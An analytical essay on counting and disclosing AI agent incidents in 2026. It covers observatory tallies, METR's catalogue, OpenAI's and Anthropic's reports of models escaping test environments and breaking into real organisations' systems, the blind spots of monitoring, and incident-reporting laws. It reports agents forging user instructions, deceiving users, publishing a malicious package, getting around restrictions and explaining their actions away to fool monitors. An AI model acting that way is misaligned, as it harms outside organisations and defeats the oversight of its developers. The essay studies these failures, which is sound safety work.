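Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attributes more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone. The headline of the Chinese report does the same, but its text reads more like a running total since monitoring began. If it is a running total, it includes incidents from late 2025 that are also among the 698 in the paper, and adding the two figures would count those incidents twice.

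The July figure looks less dramatic next to the earlier ones:

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025–8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July–7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The daily rate in July was almost the same as in the last month of the original study. The near-doubling was a recovery from a much quieter June, when the rate was about half that of March. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month after the study ended, July would have had roughly 1,900 incidents. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, but their average of 11.3 incidents a day was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

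The lack of growth between March and July is as hard to interpret as the growth before it. People may have given agents more work while the agents became better behaved. Or users may have become so used to agents ignoring instructions that they stopped posting about it.

The summer increase also has several possible explanations. Going by the figures, the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and the publicity might have encouraged users to report their own experiences. The timing could also be a coincidence, or agents might have started to misbehave more.

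Changes in method could also affect the comparison. Eastern Eye gives essentially the same definition of an incident as the original paper and says the observatory still depends on people reporting incidents on X. But neither Eastern Eye nor IT之家 says which search terms or scoring model the observatory used in July. Replacing Opus 4.6 with a newer model could change the count considerably, because most of the original incidents scored exactly 5 and a slightly stricter scorer would have excluded many of them.

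News reports give only a hint about later months. On 8 September, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, described the previous two months as the highest on record. June was far below the March peak, so either the report is mistaken or it means July and August, which would make August a record month too. The report also repeats the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

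The two articles describe the rise in severity differently. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory rated a growing proportion of incidents as higher severity "because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved", while InternetUA reports a growing share of cases with more serious consequences. These are not the same, because an agent that forges its user's approval for a harmless change may be highly deceptive without hurting anyone. The observatory says that most of its incidents caused no significant harm, whereas the language model that labelled the story for the OECD's monitor cited "injury to persons via cyberattacks".

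Recent cases vary widely in seriousness. An Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised but couldn't restore the other person's position. Another agent imitated its user's writing style to forge an instruction to delete a directory of source code. The forged instruction is more worrying than the lost place because it defeats a common safeguard, but a count gives both cases the same weight.

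### METR's 44 cases

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is much smaller. METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February to March 2026, and adds new ones as it finds them. The catalogue includes 18 cases from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies taking part in METR's assessment supplied anonymously.

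METR chose the 18 cases from its tests out of more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, picking those that seemed most interesting after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". For the public documents, it had an AI agent search for incidents and included every individual incident described in enough detail.

METR's scales for overreach and deception each have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks cases of overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and cases of deception by how hard they would have been to discover reliably.

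This system improves on the nine-point score for posts on X by separating what an agent did from how well it hid it. It also doesn't give cases higher grades for being well documented, though METR acknowledges that thin public descriptions make many cases harder to grade. Seven cases in the catalogue involve Opus 4.7, the model that does the grading, so anyone using the grades to compare companies would want to check them against those of a model from another developer.

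Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That may be true of these 44 cases, but an agent that successfully hid its actions would be much less likely to be discovered and listed, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they don't happen. METR similarly says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

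The way METR chose its cases also prevents the catalogue from showing how often agents misbehave. Picking the 18 most interesting examples from more than 100 probably makes the typical case look more serious than it is. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company that published nothing would have supplied no cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview supplied 13, and OpenAI's blog post supplied three. If the catalogue grew to 88 cases next year, the cause could be longer system cards, a better search agent or a lower standard for what counts as interesting.

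METR could calculate a cheating rate for its tests by dividing the total number of cheating solutions by the number of runs. Repeating the tests on a new model would show whether it cheated more often under the same conditions. The 18 published examples can't be used to calculate a rate, because METR chose them because they were interesting, not at random.

A hand-picked set of cases works well for showing what agents can do. One well-documented case is enough to show that agents can knowingly deceive their users, and METR has the transcripts of the cases from its own tests. The catalogue also gives a minimum for how severe the worst behaviour has been. Some cases came close in severity to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning an AI running outside its developers' control. METR thinks that sustaining such a deployment against a determined effort to shut it down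 is well beyond the abilities agents have shown so far. A later case of an agent doing this would be important even if the total number of incidents had fallen.

### Security companies' lists and surveys

Security specialists also publish lists of agent failures. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live timeline on a security blog, is meant to track every reported incident, and includes charts by AI company, agent and technique. A widely used agent could top such a chart simply because it has more users. Surveys can uncover incidents that nobody has published, but some ask whether an organisation has had a "confirmed or suspected" incident. A company with one unexplained login then counts as much as a company with a deleted database or 50 proven failures, and the share answering yes could rise because staff have become more suspicious or better at checking. A publisher that sells protection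 for AI agents benefits from a high figure, and it usually chooses the questions, the respondents and the headline. The answers may still be honest, but the share of organisations with a confirmed incident, and the definition of an incident they were given, are more informative than the combined total.

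## What AI developers disclose about their own systems

AI developers could fill many gaps in the public record because they can keep full transcripts of tests and internal use. They also know how many runs there were, which a screenshot can't show. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several other sources of information, including automated monitoring of internal coding agents, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users.

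Developers have not always reviewed all of these records. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI is now reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on its models' activity, which could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

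Developers publish accounts of single incidents, results of searches through past transcripts, and monitoring rates in system cards. An account of one incident can show that a model is capable of a behavior. A search gives the number of cases found in the transcripts searched, and a monitoring rate gives the share of a model's activity that a classifier flagged. News coverage in 2026 often confused these three kinds of disclosure.

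### One breach and 141,006 test runs

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype were taking a test of hacking ability when they escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity. Hugging Face had also detected it and announced it publicly the week before OpenAI's disclosure.

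A week later, OpenAI added that the models had got into four accounts on four other services, and into "a few accounts" during other tests. It also disclosed that the models had used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, but said this did not compromise any platform or account.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July. The search covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same company, and Anthropic counted them as one incident.

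The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Without the search, these cases would probably never have entered any database. An expert quoted in a Reuters report carried by Calcalist was particularly concerned by signs that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had detected the incidents as they happened.

The search found break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs that may have had internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system if it gets online during a hacking exercise, because many of the runs presumably had no open connection, or had a solution that Claude could find without one.

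Three incidents are also too few to show whether newer models behave better. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising that its target was real. It said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that the comparison wasn't controlled. When researchers later reran that model from points in its transcript, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic now says the model's decision to stop may have been luck.

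### The search of 481 million transcripts

The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The categories it names are red-team work, evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts), and do not include customers' conversations.

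The first stage filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million, or 1.9% of the total. Claude reviewed those in the second stage and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's tests and training hadn't caused many more break-ins of the same kind, but weaker evidence about other misbehaviour. The first stage could have missed an agent that sabotaged Anthropic's own code without going online. The second stage could have accepted a misleading explanation in a transcript, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when researchers tried it on the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

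The four incidents involved seven runs. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July rate. This doesn't mean Claude became 3,000 times safer, because the wider search added huge numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The unit also changed from runs to transcripts, and a run that uses subagents may produce several transcripts.

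The incidents also aren't independent, because all four happened in tests built by the same partner, Irregular. In August, OpenAI said that Irregular had found a similar case involving its models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One partner's set-up can therefore add incidents to two developers' totals within a few days.

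### From three to tens of thousands

| Published in 2026 | Figure | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | 3 | Incidents in which Claude broke into real systems |
| 9 September | 4 | The same, after a much wider search |
| 16 September | 6 | Incidents that OpenAI disclosed under a new process |
| 26 September | Dozens | Third parties that OpenAI had notified |
| 26 September | Tens of thousands | Incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic |
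| Early October | Over 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |
| 16 October | 4 | Further incidents that OpenAI disclosed |

Anthropic's search grew 3,400-fold, but its total rose by one because it kept counting only incidents of similar severity. A wider search alone therefore doesn't explain the jump to tens of thousands, which also requires a lower severity threshold or a smaller unit of counting.

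OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting incidents between July and September. In July it excluded its models' use of public websites because nothing was compromised. By late September it was also notifying third parties about "agent spam" (posts by its agents on other people's sites), according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It had also found 53 instances of agents posting user-provided images to hosting sites. Including these cases is sensible because leaked images can hurt people even if no agent hacked anything, but it makes the later totals hard to compare with July's.

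The change from "dozens" to "over 100" may not be an increase. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the larger figure covers notices sent by 26 September, the day the article about "dozens" appeared. Both figures count recipients, not events, so one agent that spams ten websites could lead to more notices than ten intrusions into one company.

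The largest figure comes from unnamed sources rather than a company's own publication. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, the figure in Marcus's headline. The incidents include failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some come from tests in which the companies try to make a model misbehave.

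Mills points out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small percentage of bad behaviour can produce a large count. If 20,000 of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained something an outside evaluator would object to, the rate would be 1 in 24,000, about the rate at which the July search found break-ins. This is only an illustration, because the figure Mills reports also covers OpenAI and has no published denominator.

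Counting in smaller units can produce a larger total from the same transcripts. The OECD monitor has a single entry for the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, while Anthropic counted three incidents and six runs. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and in another it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Counting every scanned target as an attempted intrusion would produce thousands of cases from that one run.

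On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* gives the result as 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, whereas the AI Incident Database records the episode as one incident with four reports.

The disclosures also don't form a usable series over time. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's six cases from September were the first under its new disclosure framework, so there are no earlier reports under it to compare them with. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, which could bring in more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini,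 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four cases from October "critical" but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

Sorting the cases by date of event would introduce a different error, because OpenAI is working backward month by month from the Hugging Face breach. Suppose its agents caused 20 incidents every month from January to July, and investigators have so far reviewed only May through July. A chart would show no incidents from January to April and 20 a month from May, which would look like a sudden increase. The missing incidents would be added as the review continued, but the news media might already have reported the first chart.

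### What the published rates are rates of

Developers and testers have published rates for Claude models that range from less than one in ten thousand to more than one in five. These rates measure very different things, although using rates seems to solve the problem of changing volume.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21% (9 of 43) | Runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations | UK AI Security Institute hacking tests with internet access deliberately on |
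| 18–25% | Destructive behaviour by Mythos Preview | Coding tests in which researchers had written the start of the model's response |
| 1.5% | Attempts by Opus 5.5 to escape its test environment | Adversarial tests that the model couldn't solve without escaping |
| 0.004% (6 of 141,006) | Runs in which Claude broke into real systems | Hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet |
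| Under 0.01% | Responses in which Mythos Preview got around a restriction | Responses checked by Anthropic's automated monitoring |

The UK institute's rate has a clear denominator, but 43 runs aren't many. If they were a random sample of how the model behaves in that test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The test may also be hard to repeat on newer models because, according to Anthropic, the institute no longer enables internet access by default. The 19 actions in 122 runs don't give a comparable rate, since one run may contain several actions.

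*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that in Anthropic's monitoring the model got around restrictions and gave subagents excessive permissions in under 0.01% of completions each. Clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in under 0.0002%. The summary also reports that the model behaved destructively in roughly a fifth of the coding tests set up to elicit such behaviour. These results are compatible because the tests measure what the model does in situations that invite bad behaviour, while the monitoring rate also depends on how often such situations come up.

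A completion is a single response from a model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, a task with 100 responses would have about a 1% chance of including at least one that did. In practice, bad responses probably cluster. The Mythos 5 break-in took 1,881 actions. If a monitor had flagged one response for each action, that episode alone would account for 0.01% of about 19 million responses. The same published rate could therefore come from one long attack or from almost two thousand brief lapses in unrelated tasks.

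Monitoring rates also leave out whatever the classifier misses. Since false alarms count towards the rate unless someone removes them, a rate under 2 in a million is possible only if the classifier raises very few false alarms or reviewers discard them. Strict classifiers tend to miss some real cases, and sceptical reviewers tend to discard some. When Anthropic checked its training environments for flaws, it found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

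Anthropic has also tested how several monitoring systems would have handled its three July incidents. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. A new offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have caught two and missed the Mythos 5 incident.

That kind of miss can seriously distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older model gets around restrictions 100 times per million responses and the monitor catches 80% of these cases. A newer model does so 200 times, but it is better at explaining its actions away, so the monitor catches only 30%. The published rate would fall from 80 to 60 per million, although the behaviour had doubled. Anthropic says it is more confident in comparisons between experimental conditions than in absolute rates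 from a single classifier. But such comparisons depend on the classifier making similar mistakes in both conditions, which is harder to assume for two different models.

The monitored activity also changes. In August 2026 Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It also added real-time blocking that ends an evaluation task when a model tries to break out. An attempt that used to produce hundreds of flagged responses might now produce one. If a system card in 2027 reports half as much circumvention as the card for Mythos Preview, the new model may be better behaved, or Anthropic may be stopping it sooner or monitoring safer work. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same stored transcripts from both models and report the results by type of task.

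### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

A developer that finds an incident can expect embarrassing headlines, possible lawsuits and pressure to stop profitable work. Searching for incidents is also expensive. Antipov (2026), in *50 петабайт улик*, puts the cost of OpenAI's review at half a million dollars a day, or about $45 million if it lasts three months. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reports that OpenAI delayed disclosing one case and links the delay to the case's similarity to the Hugging Face attack.

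Developers sometimes have better reasons for withholding details. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and other details, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects the organisations, but it also makes it harder for a database editor to tell whether a case is already recorded under another description.

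Developers that keep quiet about an incident risk somebody else publishing first. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI did, and the UK AI Security Institute published the results of its own tests. Developers may also want to present incidents in their own terms. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for disclosing its incident, then listed how its own incidents differed. Both companies also drew policy conclusions they already favoured. OpenAI argued that defenders need access to capable models, and Anthropic used its findings to support a coordinated approach to pacing AI development. The law also requires a few disclosures.

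The number of disclosures depends partly on what rivals, victims and journalists do. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to run similar searches. If five more companies did so, the number of known incidents would probably rise sharply, mostly because the searches would find older incidents.

Companies that search thoroughly for incidents also look worse than companies that don't. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious incidents in their logs. One checks 5% of its transcripts and finds five incidents. The other checks all of its transcripts with a method that catches 80% of incidents, so it publishes 80 and appears 16 times as dangerous. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the same problem, because most of its public cases come from Anthropic's system cards.

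Comparisons between companies would be less unfair if each published the size of its search alongside its incident count, as Anthropic did in both July and September. "Four incidents in 481 million transcripts" is still a poor estimate of risk, but it helps readers see that a company that reports no incidents and did no search hasn't shown a better record.

### How much harm the incidents did

Developers say most of these cases had little effect. In October, Anthropic described four categories of unintended action: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms (including the false police tip), getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. It said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had already disclosed.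 In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it still regards Hugging Face as its most severe case.

This is plausible. A shortened link rarely hurts anyone, and the news reports about tens of thousands of incidents don't point to much damage either. But the companies are judging their own conduct, and some victims didn't know anything had happened until the developer told them. First assessments of impact can also be incomplete. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had deleted records.

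Low impact may also be largely due to luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The package registry removed the package within an hour. If ordinary developers had installed it first, the same behaviour could have done far more damage. The case is fairly minor as a measure of harm, but it matters much more for predicting what agents will do.

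### Outside review

Outsiders have begun to check what the companies report. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help establish what its models had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood planned to publish the terms and scope of their work along with their findings. The UK AI Security Institute published its own report on the Mythos 5 tests on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's assessment.

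Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. Anthropic lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its employees may share confidential information with METR.

Reviewers still depend on the developer to keep the relevant records and hand them over. METR would also have to rely on samples or its own automated searches, because reading 9.2 million transcripts in eight weeks would mean reading more than 160,000 a day.

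Random samples are a weak check on a search for something this rare. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage rejected and found no sign of internet access, they could be 95% confident that the first stage had missed no more than about 0.03% of the rejected transcripts, which could still be 140,000. A better test would be to hide several hundred realistic break-ins among the transcripts, including some in which the model's output asserts that everything is simulated, and count how many the search finds.

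## Incident reports required by law

A legal duty to report incidents could make the record depend less on which developers choose to publish. But ordinary agent failures rarely meet the thresholds in existing laws, and most reports go to authorities that don't have to share them.

### Who has to report, and what

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
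| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2025 |
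| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent threat | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | 2027 |

High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or scores credit. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the law, the developer reports a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, and that authority notifies the European Commission. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

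- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

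In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission interprets "indirectly" broadly. For example, harm to a patient counts if a doctor relied on an AI system's misreading of a scan. Harm counts if it would not have happened without the incident or malfunction, which is close to the but-for test that editors of the AI Incident Database use. But the Commission excludes harm caused by unexpected user errors, so a developer may not have to report harm that it can attribute to a user's careless instruction.

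Article 73's total will also omit many of the worst cases. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system that is a medical device has to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries. Any count of patients harmed by AI will have to draw on those reports instead.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets deadlines by type of harm. It includes a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 73 lacks. A developer that signs the Code must report a harm if its model's involvement led to it "directly or indirectly", or if the developer suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The duty applies throughout a model's life, not only while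 it is on sale.

The Code's rules would make a simple count of reports misleading. A developer may include several similar incidents in the report on the first one. But an unresolved incident requires an update at least every four weeks and then a final report, so a single case that takes six months to resolve could produce about eight documents. Developers must also look for incidents in news reports, social media posts and incident databases, so public attention can raise the number of mandatory reports.

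California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

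A catastrophic risk is one where a model could "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every category except deception requires actual harm, and deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

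The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. A model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", could be a reportable incident if this showed an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act that December brought it closer to California's law. Mengesha and colleagues describe both state laws as limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

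### Three ordinary failures

Suppose that an agent deletes a folder of family photographs while tidying a desktop. Another agent, asked to compare flights, buys a non-refundable ticket for $900. A third gets stuck on a task, finds a password online and uses it to enter another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and each agent runs on a model that Article 55 and the state laws cover. A plain reading of the rules, with all of them in force, gives these results:

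| | Deleted folder | Unauthorised purchase | Another company's server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 73 | No | No | No |
| Article 55 and the Code | Probably not | No | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Probably not |

Article 73 doesn't apply because none of the three agents is a high-risk system. Even if one were, it would be unclear whether the loss of the photographs counts as serious damage to property. Under the draft guidance, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and whether the loss is permanent also matters. A deleted folder fits that description well. But the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, and the photographs had no purchase price.

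California has already applied SB 53's reporting threshold to a case of the third failure. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the state said that this didn't meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which didn't trigger the law either. The public knows about these incidents because victims and developers disclosed them voluntarily.

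If agents caused each of the three failures 100 times in a year, California would receive no mandatory reports. The EU's AI Office might learn of up to 100 of the 300 cases, possibly through far fewer than 100 reports if the developer combined similar cases. So the lack of a report is almost no evidence that an agent behaved well.

### What the public will see

Neither EU duty requires totals to be published. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different parts of the EU system, and that no one is required to combine them.

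California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on critical safety incidents every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to a California Legislature analysis, so readers may not learn which models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) noted.

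The report will cover incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one, so a backlog could distort the trend, as in the AI Incident Database. Both developers and members of the public can submit incident reports, so the office may receive several about the same event. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, an incident report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The listed information doesn't include how much the model was being used, so even the office couldn't calculate a harm rate from the incident reports alone.

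The threshold may also change soon. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended expanded incident reporting, citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. That seems sensible, given what the current threshold leaves out. But if lawmakers lower the threshold in 2027, a later report could show a surge made up entirely of events the old law didn't cover.

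### What crash reports show about changing thresholds

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, issued a Standing General Order that made companies report certain crashes. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. NHTSA publishes the reports as data that anyone can download.

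The order avoids most of the arguments about causation that arise with AI incident databases. A company has to report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of fault, so nobody has to decide what a machine intended before counting the crash. But the total isn't a count of failures by automated vehicles, because it can include crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light.

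Companies reported crashes at different rates even with a mandate. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they could send crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often relied on customers to tell them about a crash, and a customer may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers.

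Until June 2025, a driver-assistance crash had to be reported if a vehicle was towed away, even if nobody was hurt and no airbag opened. Under the amended order, towing alone no longer made these crashes reportable. Minor crashes involving self-driving vehicles had to be reported only if they caused more than $1,000 of property damage.

Suppose companies had been reporting 100 driver-assistance crashes a year, 40 of them only because a vehicle was towed. Under the narrower rule, the count would fall to 60 even if the number of crashes stayed the same. An analyst can make the years comparable by removing the 40 from each earlier year, because the older reports record towing, airbags and injuries. Analysts can't instead add such crashes to the later years, because companies no longer report them. Adjusting for the $1,000 rule is also harder if an older report doesn't give the cost of the damage.

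If California changes SB 53's reporting rules, it could record which incidents would also have qualified under the old rules, so that analysts can still compare incident counts across years.

Crashes can also be measured per mile driven, although NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own mileage. Its cumulative total of driverless miles grew eightfold in 15 months, from about 7.1 million up to October 2023 to 56.7 million up to January 2025. If its cumulative crashes had grown fourfold over the same period, a chart of crash reports would have looked alarming even though its overall crash rate had halved.

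Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is fair only if similar shares of their crashes are reported. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police. A robotaxi company has to report many minor bumps that a human driver would settle privately or ignore, so comparing all its reports with police records of human crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing only serious crashes is fairer because few of them go unrecorded for either group.

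### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries where failures can cause death or other serious harm: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It found that a reporting system rarely both holds companies accountable and helps an industry learn from its mistakes. People are less willing to describe what went wrong to an agency that can fine them for it.

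Mandatory reporting systems usually cover severe harm, and they depend heavily on clear wording. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. According to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Car manufacturers facing vague rules about safety defects denied that the defects existed or were related to safety.

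SB 53 could give an AI developer similar leeway, because the developer has to judge whether a model's deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Two honest developers could easily disagree about that, and one that wanted to avoid a report could readily argue that the increase wasn't material.

Voluntary reporting systems can capture incidents that mandatory ones miss. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent it over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.

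Aviation's approach doesn't transfer easily to other industries. American railways set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because the companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. AI also has hardly any labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

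Near misses are the main reason to want a voluntary reporting channel. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Neither state law would normally require a developer to report an agent's near miss, and the Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

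Anonymity may persuade some people to report, such as employees who fear dismissal. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But investigators can't ask an anonymous reporter for the agent's logs. Confidential reporting, in which the receiving agency knows the reporter's identity but keeps it from others, seems better suited to agent failures.

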